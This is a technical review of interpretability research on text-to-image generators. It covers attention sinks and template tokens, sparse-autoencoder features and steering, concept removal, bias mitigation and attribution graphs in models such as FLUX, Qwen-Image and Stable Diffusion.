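Image generators can use padding in a similar way. Many extend every prompt to a fixed length with meaningless padding tokens. *Padding Tone* (2025) describes a test on FLUX that kept the original run's padding tokens but replaced the prompt's tokens before every attention block with tokens from a prompt made only of padding. The resulting pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the originals, compared with 0.46 when all the text tokens came from the padding-only prompt.

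For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding tokens alone produced a cosy style but not the scene. They contained almost nothing about the prompt when they left the text encoder, so they must have gained the style information inside the generator. Padding had little effect in Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, which use cross-attention and also have frozen text encoders. This makes sense because their text tokens can't change during denoising.

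### Template tokens in Qwen-Image

In Qwen-Image, which wraps the prompt in a chat format, five formatting tokens follow the prompt: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. Li and colleagues measured how much attention the image patches give to these *template tokens* and to the prompt, averaging over heads, blocks and denoising steps. GenEval is a set of 553 short prompts that test whether a generator draws the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

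| Generator | Prompts | Attention to template | Attention to prompt | Ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | "An apple" | 23% | 2.0% | 4.6 |
| Qwen-Image | GenEval | 19% | 4.6% | 6.4 |
| FLUX.2 | GenEval | 22% | 1.6% | 3.3 |
| Krea-2-Turbo | GenEval | 11% | 5.3% | 3.1 |

The rest of the attention goes to other image patches. For the prompt "An apple", the marker that closes the user's turn received more than 13% of the patches' attention at the highest noise level, over six times as much as "apple". With long prompts of about 82 tokens, the whole prompt received more attention than the template, but the template still received about seven times as much per token.

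Two experiments suggest that template tokens pick up little of the prompt's meaning in the text encoder. Li and colleagues combined one prompt's tokens with another prompt's template tokens, and the picture still showed the first prompt's content. They also averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and used the average in place of the template tokens of 40 new prompts. The median similarity to the original pictures was 0.99, where 1 means identical. In a few cases the object or the number of objects changed, and sometimes the picture became a generic portrait of a person, which the model also draws for an empty prompt. Stronger guidance towards the prompt largely corrected these errors.

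#### Tracing the route

To find out how the object's identity moves through the network, Li and colleagues used a version of Qwen-Image that can draw a picture in a single denoising step. They blocked the template tokens' attention to other tokens, starting with the first block and adding one block at a time:

- When they blocked attention to the *prompt*, the apple stayed largely intact.
- When they blocked attention to the *image patches*, the apple disappeared within two blocks, although blocking the first block alone had little effect.

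The patches enter the first block as pure noise, so the template tokens can't get any information about an apple from them there. By the second block, the patches must contain that information. Li and colleagues therefore propose that the patches take in the prompt in the first block, the template tokens read it from the patches in the second, and later blocks read it from the template tokens. The template tokens would then act as registers.

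They also ran the model on "An apple" and "A banana" and copied attention heads, including their queries, keys and values, from the banana run into the apple run. Starting with the heads that attend most to the prompt did not produce a banana and pushed the picture towards the generic portrait. When they started with the heads that attend *least* to the prompt, the apple turned into a banana after they had copied only about 18% of the 1,440 heads.

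This shows that attention to the prompt is a poor guide to which heads determine the object. But it doesn't show that the template tokens hold the object's identity, because copying a head also copies its signals for the image patches. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues copied the queries, keys and values for only one group of tokens at a time. Copying them for the template tokens disrupted the apple early, while copying them for the prompt tokens changed little until nearly every block was included, and neither produced a banana. They conclude that the image patches in particular, and the prompt tokens to some extent, also carry part of the object's identity.

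The first two stages of the proposed route have better support than the last. The blocking experiment shows that the template tokens depend on information from the patches, though some of the damage could come from giving them unfamiliar activations. Li and colleagues found that the patches barely attend to the template in the first block, and that this attention reaches half its later level only around block 11. Yet copying heads from only the first ten blocks was enough to turn the apple into a banana. The template may therefore contribute more to maintaining the object than to determining which object appears.

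#### Removing the heads that read the prompt

If later layers rarely depend on the prompt itself, removing the heads that attend most to the prompt should do little harm. Li and colleagues tested this on the full generator during the last 80% of denoising steps. HPSv3 is an automatic estimate of how much people would like the pictures.

| Heads removed, out of 1,440 | GenEval accuracy | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
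| None | 76.1% | 9.56 |
| 288 with most attention to the prompt | 75.5% | 9.29 |
| 360 with most attention to the prompt | 74.7% | 8.76 |
| 288 with most attention to the template | 69.6% | 8.03 |
| 288 at random | 51.3% | 4.86 |

Removing 360 heads reduces computation in the attention layers by 20% and accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, though the estimated appeal of the pictures falls more noticeably. Li and colleagues overstate the result when they call the prompt-reading heads "causally inert", because the test left those heads in place for the first 20% of the steps, when they matter most if the generator determines the object early.

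As the last row shows, randomly chosen heads were much more important than those that attend most to the template. Many heads exchange information only between image patches, and removing even a small fraction of these breaks the picture into unconnected pieces.

### What happens when attention sinks are removed?

An *attention sink* is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention. Sinks can occur because the softmax makes a head's weights add up to one, so all the weight must be distributed even when no token is relevant. A token with a high weight may still contribute little, because its contribution is the weight multiplied by its value vector. For example, a formatting marker with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 would contribute a vector of length 0.09, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 would contribute one of length 0.5.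 Even when a token contributes a lot, its original label may not describe what it now contains, as with padding in FLUX.

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether Stable Diffusion 3 needs its attention sinks, the tokens that receive the most attention. At each denoising step, they blocked attention to the top token for each head in one middle layer. Across the GenEval prompts, this hardly changed how well the pictures matched the prompts, with the CLIP score moving by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to 0.0007). The match also did not measurably worsen when they blocked sinks in three layers, or in a smaller test on SDXL.

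Sinks influence how the picture looks, even if the model can match the prompt without them. When Wu and Summa blocked the top token for all heads at once, the visible difference on the LPIPS scale was 0.35, compared with 0.05 for a random token. Blocking ten or more top tokens also lowered an automatic estimate of human preference more than blocking random ones did.

These results don't contradict the findings on Qwen-Image, because Wu and Summa blocked sinks in at most three layers, and the other layers could still use the same tokens. Wu and Summa didn't identify which text tokens were the sinks. Padding tokens are plausible candidates, because Stable Diffusion 3 uses them during denoising.

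Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, compared two diffusion models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, with Infinity-2B. Infinity-2B is autoregressive, which means that it builds each part of the picture from the parts already generated, in this case from coarse to fine. The location of the sinks differed considerably:

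- **Stable Diffusion 3:** Wu and Summa found that over 99.9% of the strongest sinks were text tokens.
- **FLUX.1:** sinks occurred in the text, at the boundary between text and image, and in a corner of the picture. The share among image tokens rose from 41% early in the run to 50% late.
- **Z-Image:** most sinks were text tokens, and only 7% to 13% were image tokens.
- **Infinity-2B:** the first token, which represents the whole picture at the coarsest scale, was among the five strongest sinks in every head.

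Removing three common sink positions from FLUX.1 throughout the run lowered GenEval accuracy only from 67.1% to 64.8%, and the score on a benchmark with longer prompts rose slightly. Removing the first token from Infinity-2B lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 11.4%, but when the removal began at the fourth of the model's 13 scales, accuracy was 62.9%. The first token is essential early on, but this may be because it contains the coarse picture, whether or not it is also a sink.

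Li, Yang and colleagues also added one trained register to FLUX.1 and left the rest of the model unchanged. GenEval accuracy rose to 68.9%, but the register was the strongest sink in only about 0.5% of heads. The small gain may therefore have little to do with redirecting attention.

Registers helped more in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues, 2026), which compared generators trained with and without them. In a small model that works directly on pixels, registers improved FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 7.39 to 5.30. In generators that work on compressed images, registers helped less or did harm.

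Starodubcev and colleagues found no unusually long patch tokens in most of their generators. They suggest this is because every patch must contribute to the denoising result, so the model can't reuse any for storage. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) does report outlier tokens inside such models, but describes them mainly by their degraded content rather than their length, so the two studies may partly measure different things.

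The registers that Starodubcev and colleagues added took on different roles. A probe could classify the picture with about 90% accuracy from some registers, but with only about 2% accuracy from those with the longest vectors. In DINOv2, by contrast, the tokens with the longest vectors contained the most information about the whole picture.

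## Which features do image generators contain, and do they control the picture?

Features in an image generator are easier to check than features in a classifier, because changing a generator's feature produces a new picture that people can look at. The first systematic attempt to check them this way dates from 2018, when the leading generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. During training, a second network learns to tell these pictures from real photographs, while the generator learns to produce pictures that are harder to tell apart from them.

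### Adding and removing objects in a GAN

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied GANs that each generate one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms. The researchers matched units to objects in the generated pictures using the same kind of overlap score that *Network Dissection* uses for classifiers. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables of many colours and shapes, seen from many viewpoints, with an overlap score (intersection over union) of 0.34. In a living-room GAN with 14 convolutional layers, most units that matched objects were in layers 4 to 7, while units in the last layers matched materials, edges and colours.

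A unit can match tables without causing them to appear, so Bau and colleagues forced sets of units off, by setting them to zero, or on, by setting them to a fixed high value. They measured the *average causal effect*, the average share of pixels showing the object with the units on minus the share with them off. If trees cover 30% of the pixels with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect is 25 percentage points before scaling by how common trees are. Single units rarely had enough effect, so they used an optimisation procedure to choose sets of about 20 from the 512 units in a layer.

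Turning off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller but rarely disappeared, and windows were just as hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN never learned to draw a conference room without chairs because chairs define such rooms. Alternatively, the information about chairs may be spread over many more than 20 units.

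Turning units on had an effect only in some places. When Bau and colleagues activated the door units on a building, a door appeared whose size, orientation and style suited the wall. Activating them in the sky or on a tree produced no door. Later layers must therefore suppress the signal where it doesn't fit, but the researchers couldn't explain how. An interactive tool built on these interventions lets people add or remove objects in a scene.

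The method also helped repair pictures. A person looking through each unit's top images needed about ten minutes in total to find 20 units that produced visible flaws. Turning these off improved FID, the statistical distance from real photographs, from 43.16 to 27.14, while turning off 20 random units left it at 43.17. These scores come from pictures that strongly activate the faulty units, so the improvement in a typical picture is probably smaller.

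### Sparse features in SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of single units to study SDXL Turbo. This faster version of SDXL needs only one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that feed information from the prompt into the image patches. Each block adds an update to the activation, and Surkov and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the updates from each of the four blocks that affect the picture most. The training data came from one-step runs on 1.5 million prompts. The best SAEs had 5,120 features, with 160 active at each position.

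To switch on a feature with direction *f* in part of the picture, they changed the update at each position (*i*, *j*) to

Δ′<sub>*ij*</sub> = Δ<sub>*ij*</sub> + *A<sub>ij</sub>* *f*

where *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the chosen strength inside the marked area and zero elsewhere. Trying this out by hand suggested a different role for each block, listed here in the order in which the network runs them:

- down.2.1 determines the overall composition.
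- mid.0 has a less clear role and seems to represent more abstract information.
- up.0.0 adds local details, provided that they suit the surroundings.
- up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style.

Other generators determine composition before style over many denoising steps. SDXL Turbo seems to follow a similar order across the layers of a single step, though Surkov and colleagues call this a preliminary hypothesis.

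The features also worked without retraining in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the original SDXL. The original SDXL needed one adjustment because it runs the network both with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two results. A feature added to both runs largely cancels out, so Surkov and colleagues added it to the run with the prompt and subtracted it from the run without it.

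#### The RIEBench editing test

To measure these effects, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, which transfers features between two runs whose prompts differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. It works as follows:

1. Generate both pictures from the same noise and outline the animal in each with a segmentation model.
2. Rank the features by their share of the total feature strength inside the outline in the edited run, minus their share in the original run. A feature with shares of 6% and 1% scores 0.05.
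3. Run the original prompt again, add the top features from the edited run and subtract those of the original animal.
4. Measure how well the result matches the edited prompt (CLIP similarity) and how much it differs from the original picture (LPIPS).

Surkov and colleagues tested nine kinds of edit. They checked 50 prompt pairs of each kind by hand and kept 296 in total, between 20 and 47 per kind. For the same amount of change to the picture, changing SAE features produced pictures that matched the edited prompt better than changing single units did in eight of the nine kinds. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often just moved elsewhere.

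SAE features also did better in those eight kinds than the much simpler method of copying the block's whole update inside the outline. But Surkov and colleagues call the simpler method "highly effective" too, and transferring more SAE features brings the result closer to that of copying the whole update. The SAE's main advantage is allowing smaller, more selective edits.

Most of the features selected for changes of colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, and most of those selected for other edits came from up.0.0. Few came from the composition block, although its features had strong effects in the manual trials. Few may have been selected because the two runs share their noise and most of their prompt, so their compositions hardly differ. The ranking is also only indirect evidence of what each block does, because it is based on differences in activation rather than on effects.

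### Larger generators

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs in the usual way on the residual stream of FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. More than 99% of the features were dead, probably because a few dozen directions contain most of the variation in the activations. If one direction varies between −100 and 100 and another between −1 and 1, a 1% error in the first adds as much to the training loss as ignoring the second completely, so the SAE uses its features for the first. Rescaling all directions to equal variance before training reduced the share of dead features to less than 30%.

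The same study tested *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations* (ITDA), which builds a dictionary in minutes. The dictionary's entries are recorded activations rather than learned directions, and ITDA adds an activation whenever the existing entries reconstruct it badly. ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size.

Shabalin and colleagues compared how easy the features were to interpret by having a language model describe what each feature's top images had in common, then judge whether other images fitted the description. SAE and ITDA features scored about equally well and generally better than single MLP units, though a few units had exceptionally high scores. The researchers also noticed by eye that SAE features tended to represent objects such as hats and faces, while ITDA features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, a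 difference the scores did not show.

Steering FLUX.1 worked only when the prompt was already related to the feature. An anime-style feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features could remove only small details. Steering at all seven steps instead of the first five caused visible flaws. As with the GAN's doors, the effect of a feature depends on the rest of the activation.

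Shabalin and colleagues trained mostly on single-step runs. In a generator with many steps, activations also change with the noise level, which can make it harder for one SAE to describe them all. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, addressed this for PixArt-α, another diffusion transformer, by adjusting each activation *x* before the SAE encodes it:

*x*<sub>mod</sub> = *x* · (1 + scale) + shift

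The scale and shift depend on the denoising step. Suppose the same property produces a value of 2 at one step, where the scale is 0.5, and 6 at another, where the scale is −0.5. If the shift is −1 at both steps, multiplying the value by one plus the scale and then adding the shift gives 2 each time, so one feature can represent the property at both steps.

On activations outside the training set, this adjustment lowered the average squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.944. Training an ordinary SAE on a random sixteenth of each picture's tokens raised the similarity more, to 0.962, and adding the adjustment raised it only to 0.964. Together with the transfer from one-step to multi-step SDXL, these results suggest that many features are common to all denoising steps.

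### What successful steering proves

If adding a direction to a model's activations changes the picture as intended, later layers must respond to that direction, but the model may not use it without this intervention. Suppose a later layer makes an area redder in proportion to the first of two units, and the model normally produces red by adding (1, 0). Adding five times (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4), raises the first unit by 3, so it also makes the area redder, even if no ordinary prompt produces an activation in that direction.

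Most steering experiments with sparse features test only whether adding the feature has an effect. Stronger evidence that a feature controls a property would show that the feature is active whenever the property appears in a normally generated image, and that setting the feature to zero removes the property. The GAN experiments did roughly this for curtains and people.

Conversely, a feature with a clear meaning may be useless for editing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, therefore tested whether a written request is enough to find a feature that produces the requested change. They trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers. For each feature, they took the 64 image patches that activated it most, converted them into vectors with the image-text model SigLIP 2, and averaged the vectors. To make a dress red, they subtracted the text vector for "dress" from the one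 for "red dress" and chose the feature whose average was most similar to the difference. They then added that feature's direction inside the outline of the dress.

Over 1,000 edits, steering a single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement of a reference method that also used activations from a run with the target prompt. This figure is optimistic because Xu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each edit after seeing the results, and used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the pictures. Stronger steering can also make an edit worse. In one example, doubling the strength did not improve the match with "red dress" but nearly doubled the change outside the dress.

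### Making an image that excites a generator's feature

Steering shows what a feature does to the picture, but not what activates it. Top images show what activates it, but they may have many things in common. In May 2026, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, proposed *latent visualization by optimization*, which adapts feature visualization to diffusion models. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and made several changes to the method used for classifiers:

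- They chose up to three denoising steps for each feature, those at which it was most often among the 20 most active, and made a separate image for each.
- They optimised the compressed latent instead of the pixels, which was about ten times faster.
- They could add fresh noise to the latent before every pass, because the network expects a noisy input. This helped with some features and made others worse.
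- They started from a picture generated while steering with the feature. When they started from random noise instead, the result stayed noise.
- They penalised latent values outside the range from −3 to 3, which the decoder turns into overexposed colours. The penalty is the average of ReLU(|*z*| − 3)², so a value of 5 costs 4 and a value of 2 costs nothing.

The clearest example is an SAE feature whose top images share no object or texture. Its optimised images show coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, at every chosen step and from several random starts. Szokalski and Modrzejewski then looked at the top images again and found that they were all composed along the same diagonal. Steering with the feature produced only uniform grey-beige strokes. Another SAE feature gave human figures at two of its three steps. The results for single units were less coherent. For example,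 one unit mixed eyes, paws, feathers and fur, and its top images showed dogs, cats and bears.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all the images by eye, tuned the method on the first 30 units and the first 30 SAE features of one layer, and presented selected examples. They also interpret high activations inconsistently. The animal unit reached 14.3 on an optimised image, compared with 3 to 5 normally, which they take as a sign that the optimisation found an unnatural input, but they treat the diagonal feature's 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4, as support for their interpretation. Mirroring the top images would be a better test, because a feature for this diagonal should be much less active on the mirrored images.

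### Removing a concept

Companies may want a generator to stop drawing a certain artist's style or explicit content. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) did this by changing SAE features while the generator runs, without altering its weights. They trained one SAE for styles and one for objects, each on a different block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using activations from all 50 denoising steps. To find the features for a concept, they compared each feature's share of total activation on pictures with and without the concept, the kind of score that RIEBench later adopted. On average, about two features per object were enough.

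If such a feature has an above-average strength *a*, SAeUron replaces it with

*a*′ = γ μ *a*

where μ is the feature's average strength on pictures of the concept and γ is negative. With γ = −1, μ = 2 and *a* = 3, the new strength is −6. Removing the feature would give zero, so SAeUron actually steers the picture away from the concept. Its success therefore doesn't show that the generator needs the feature to draw the concept.

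The test used a version of Stable Diffusion trained on 20 objects in 50 styles. The table compares SAeUron with three of the nine other methods in the study. ESD and SalUn retrain parts of the generator, while UCE calculates new weights for the layers that take in the prompt. A removal succeeds if a classifier no longer recognises the concept, and the other columns show how often it still recognises the other concepts.

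| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |

SAeUron has the best overall result for styles. For objects, SalUn is better in all three columns, and SAeUron's removals often damage the picture's style. A high removal rate alone means little, because a ruined picture also counts as a successful removal. This probably explains some of UCE's results.

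Cywiński and Deja also tried to bring removed concepts back by optimising five extra tokens at the start of the prompt. This made SAeUron's removal only slightly less effective, but the other methods became much worse. SAeUron makes generation take about 10% longer, and it works less well on concepts missing from the SAE's training data. The main test included no such concepts, because the SAE's 81,600 training prompts covered all the objects and styles in the test.

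*SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that an SAE trained without labels may spread one concept over several features, so that removing the concept takes more work. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "car" can leave "red car" intact, and that erasing "red car" can affect "red bus". The table would not reveal such errors, because it only covers whole categories of objects and styles. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also may not apply to larger models. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) reports that methods that calculate new weights directly, such as UCE, become less effective on SDXL.

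### Tracing and changing stereotypes

Generators often draw people in a given occupation with the same gender or skin colour, even when the prompt mentions neither. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) looks for sparse features that contribute to this bias and strengthens or weakens only those. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead searches two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, for the layers involved in the bias.

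Researchers generated pictures from pairs of prompts with the same occupation but a different gender or race. During the early denoising steps, they copied one layer's output for the image patches from the second prompt's run into the first, then measured how similar the first picture became to the second. In FLUX.1, the effect was largest at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. The similarity score compares whole pictures, so it can also reflect changes in pose or background.

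For each attribute, Chen and colleagues then learned a direction to add at the selected layers, without using an SAE. They tested it on portraits of people in 100 occupations, using an automatic classifier to label gender and race. Their fairness score is 1 if all groups appear equally often and 0 if only one appears. A 90% to 10% split between two groups scores 0.2. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3. Fair Diffusion is a simpler method that adds instructions to the prompt. The last column is an automatic estimate of image quality when balancing gender and race together.

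| Method | Gender | Race | Gender and race | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.749 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.452 | 0.504 |
| FairFlow, random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 | 0.743 |
| FairFlow, selected layers | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 | 0.670 |

FairFlow balances the groups about as well as Fair Diffusion or better, damages the pictures much less, and adds only 0.056 seconds per image. Chen and colleagues conclude that stereotypes depend on a few layers. But steering at random layers achieved 65% to 72% of the improvement in fairness and kept image quality higher, so the selected layers are useful places to intervene, but other layers matter too.

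The method also doesn't remove the stereotype. The operator sets the proportions of the groups by choosing which direction to add and how often. Adding a learned direction can make a picture show a woman even if the generator's usual tendency to show men comes from somewhere else.

Another experiment offers some evidence about how the bias develops. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text tokens of a neutral prompt became more similar to those of a stereotyped prompt early in generation. Steering only the image patches shifted the text tokens away from the stereotyped prompt. The patches can therefore influence how the model represents the prompt, which is expected because text and image tokens attend to each other.

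### Concepts that generators draw too rarely or too often

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAE features to compare a generator's pictures with real ones. They took photographs with captions, had Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky draw pictures from the same captions, and ran both sets through DINOv2 and an archetypal SAE with 32,000 features. For each feature *k*, they calculated

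δ(*k*) = σ(average strength in generated pictures − average strength in photographs)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). Equal averages give 0.5. A feature counts as suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9, which requires a difference of about 2.2 in either direction. Suppressed features included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated ones included wooden backgrounds and palm trees.

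A list of labels would probably not include the white space on documents, so the search can find problems that nobody thought to look for. However, it can miss rare concepts because of the formula it uses. If a feature's average strength in photographs is 0.1 and the generator never draws it, δ is still about 0.48.

The features belong to DINOv2, not to the generators. A low score may mean that the generator can't draw a bird feeder, that it ignores this part of the caption, or that it draws bird feeders in a way that DINOv2 doesn't recognise. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to look for a bird-feeder feature in the generator's own activations and test what happens when they strengthen it.

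## Can the steps by which a generator builds an object be traced?

*DifFRACT* traces how features activate one another in FLUX.1[schnell], a version of FLUX.1 that needs only four denoising steps. In the first 19 of the generator's 57 transformer blocks, text and image tokens have separate weights and exchange information only through attention, so each block has one MLP for text and one for images. The researchers trained a transcoder, which is a sparse stand-in for an MLP, for each of the 32 MLPs in the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 features.

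The transcoders scale and shift their input to suit the denoising step, much as TIDE does for sparse autoencoders. When the researchers retrained the transcoders of two blocks without this adjustment, the ones for the text stream had about twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The adjustment hardly mattered in the image stream.

### Calculating what activated a feature

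Each graph explains one target feature at one position, for one prompt and one denoising step. As with the attribution graphs for recognition models, the researchers run the generator once and fix the attention weights, and the numbers by which the normalisation layers divide, at their values in that run. They also replace each MLP with its transcoder and add back the transcoder's recorded error. None of this changes the output for this particular input. But the target's value before its ReLU is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors and the model's inputs (the encoded prompt and the noisy picture), plus a constant. An earlier feature contributes

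*A* = *z* (*g* · *f*)

where *z* is the feature's strength and *f* is the direction it adds to the residual stream. The gradient *g* lists how much the target changes for a small change in each entry of the residual stream at that point.

Suppose *g* is (2, −0.5), with all numbers here invented. A "cat" feature with strength 3 and direction (0.6, 0.8) contributes 3 × (1.2 − 0.4) = 2.4. A "dog" feature with strength 2 and direction (0, 1) contributes 2 × (−0.5) = −1. If the errors add 0.5 and the inputs add 0.6, the target's value is 2.5 plus the constant.

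To extend the graph, the method repeats this calculation for the earlier features, always choosing those that seem to influence the target most. It stops after 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one GPU. The graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes. At most 1,000 of these are features, and most of the rest are errors and inputs, which are counted separately at each position. Merging nodes that differ only in position leaves about 900. Pruning then keeps the features that account for 80% of the influence in each stream and the connections that account for 98% of the remaining influence.

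A typical graph for an image feature still has 310 nodes and about 16,000 connections, so the researchers looked at 50 to 100 nodes per graph and grouped similar features by hand.

### From the prompt to the picture

The researchers traced 20 image features at all four denoising steps and measured how much of the total attribution came from the text stream. They repeated the analysis on FLUX.1[dev], which takes 50 steps, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at steps with similar noise levels.

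| Noise level | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

A high share at the start is expected, because the image patches contain only noise. The later decline is more informative, and it is much slower in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

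An intervention on FLUX.1[schnell] supports this result. The researchers multiplied the strengths of the text features for "cat" by −30 in 36 pictures of cats. This removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two. The intervention shows when the features can affect the picture but, like SAeUron's negative strengths, it doesn't show that they are necessary for drawing a cat. The timing agrees with the evidence that generators set the layout early.

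Features also respond to different things at different depths. In block 6, image features respond to edges and colours. The colour features are most active in the first two steps and the edge features in the last two. Block 12 has features for bicycles, cat eyes and hands gripping things, and others for reflections and shadows. Block 18 has features for the composition, such as the surface on which objects stand. By then, most of the text features the researchers examined respond to the prompt's first word or to the marker at its end. The researchers suggest that the prompt's content has already passed into the image stream.

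### Features that shape an object indirectly

A graph can reveal features that a search for a concept's most active features would miss. In the graph for "baseball bat", some text features, which the researchers call concept features, respond to those words. Others, called context features, respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove". The researchers multiplied each group by −15 in 48 pictures, and annotators judged the results without knowing which group had been changed.

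Suppressing the context features left a bat-shaped object with no sign of baseball in 87.5% of the pictures, compared with 27.1% for the concept features. Suppressing the concept features replaced or removed the object in 45.8%, compared with 6.3% for the context features. The first difference is less certain than it looks, because the figure for context features was only 37.5% when a vision-language model judged the same pictures. The model still labelled many of the plain sticks as baseball bats.

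The graph for a cat feature contains a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and has many negative connections. The researchers suspected that this text feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs, and tested this on 36 pictures of dogs. Inverting the text feature alone never produced a cat. Multiplying the dog features by −60 removed the dog in 29 pictures but produced only one cat. Multiplying the dog features by −20 and the text feature by −30 turned the dog into a cat in 13 pictures.

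The suppressor probably contributes to this effect, but the experiment doesn't isolate its role because nobody tested the dog features at −20 on their own. This weaker change may leave more of an animal for the generator to turn into a cat.

### The white stop sign

When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1[schnell] usually draws a red one. In the graph for an image feature that responds to red areas, text features on the words "stop sign" increase the red feature's activation more than those for "white" reduce it. Multiplying the red feature by −80 corrected only a minority of pictures. When the researchers also suppressed three of the text features that contribute to it, they got the requested colour in 26 to 30 of 30 pictures for each of three prompts: a white stop sign, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate.

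Changing four features instead of one could explain this improvement, so the researchers compared several ways of choosing the three extra features. One method, *co-activation*, picks the features that tend to be active with the red feature across 48 prompts. A single annotator judged 240 pictures for each method without knowing which method had produced them.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
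|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Red feature and the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Red feature and three chosen by co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

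Features chosen with the graph produced the requested colour more often than features chosen by co-activation, but the difference is not statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects, 33 compared with 52. Those 33 include all 30 pictures for one prompt, a blue strawberry, so only three came from the other seven prompts. But three of the eight prompts came from the earlier trial, in which the same features had already worked, and in the vision-language model's ratings the difference in destroyed objects was smaller and not significant.

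The graph's advantage was larger on the other two generators, where only the vision-language model evaluated the results. On FLUX.1[dev], the graph's features gave the requested colour in 81.9% of cases and destroyed the object in 7.2%, compared with 62.7% and 31.3% for co-activation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 65.7% and 33.3% for the graph, and 41.4% and 57.6% for co-activation. These figures cover only pictures in which the object was red before the intervention.

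### Where the tracing falls short

In some failures, the text stream contains the right information but the picture doesn't reflect it. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", text features for emptiness are active, but the generator usually draws the cat anyway. Amplifying these features raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, while suppressing the cat features removed the cat every time.

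A similar weakness appears with numbers. When prompted for five objects, the generator drew 5.31 on average. Amplifying the features for "three" lowered the average to 4.33, but amplifying those for "five" raised it to 6.44. The features seem to represent "more" and "fewer" rather than exact numbers.

The graphs are also incomplete. In pruned graphs of image features, earlier features account for only 46% of the value to be explained, errors for 30%, and the model's inputs for 12%. For text features, earlier features account for 84%. The researchers also tested the graphs' predictions by removing single features from the original generator and measuring the effects. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

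Like other attribution graphs, these don't show why a patch attends to a particular word, and they cover only the first 16 of the 57 blocks. In an exploratory search, the researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, so the examples show what tracing can find but not how often it succeeds.

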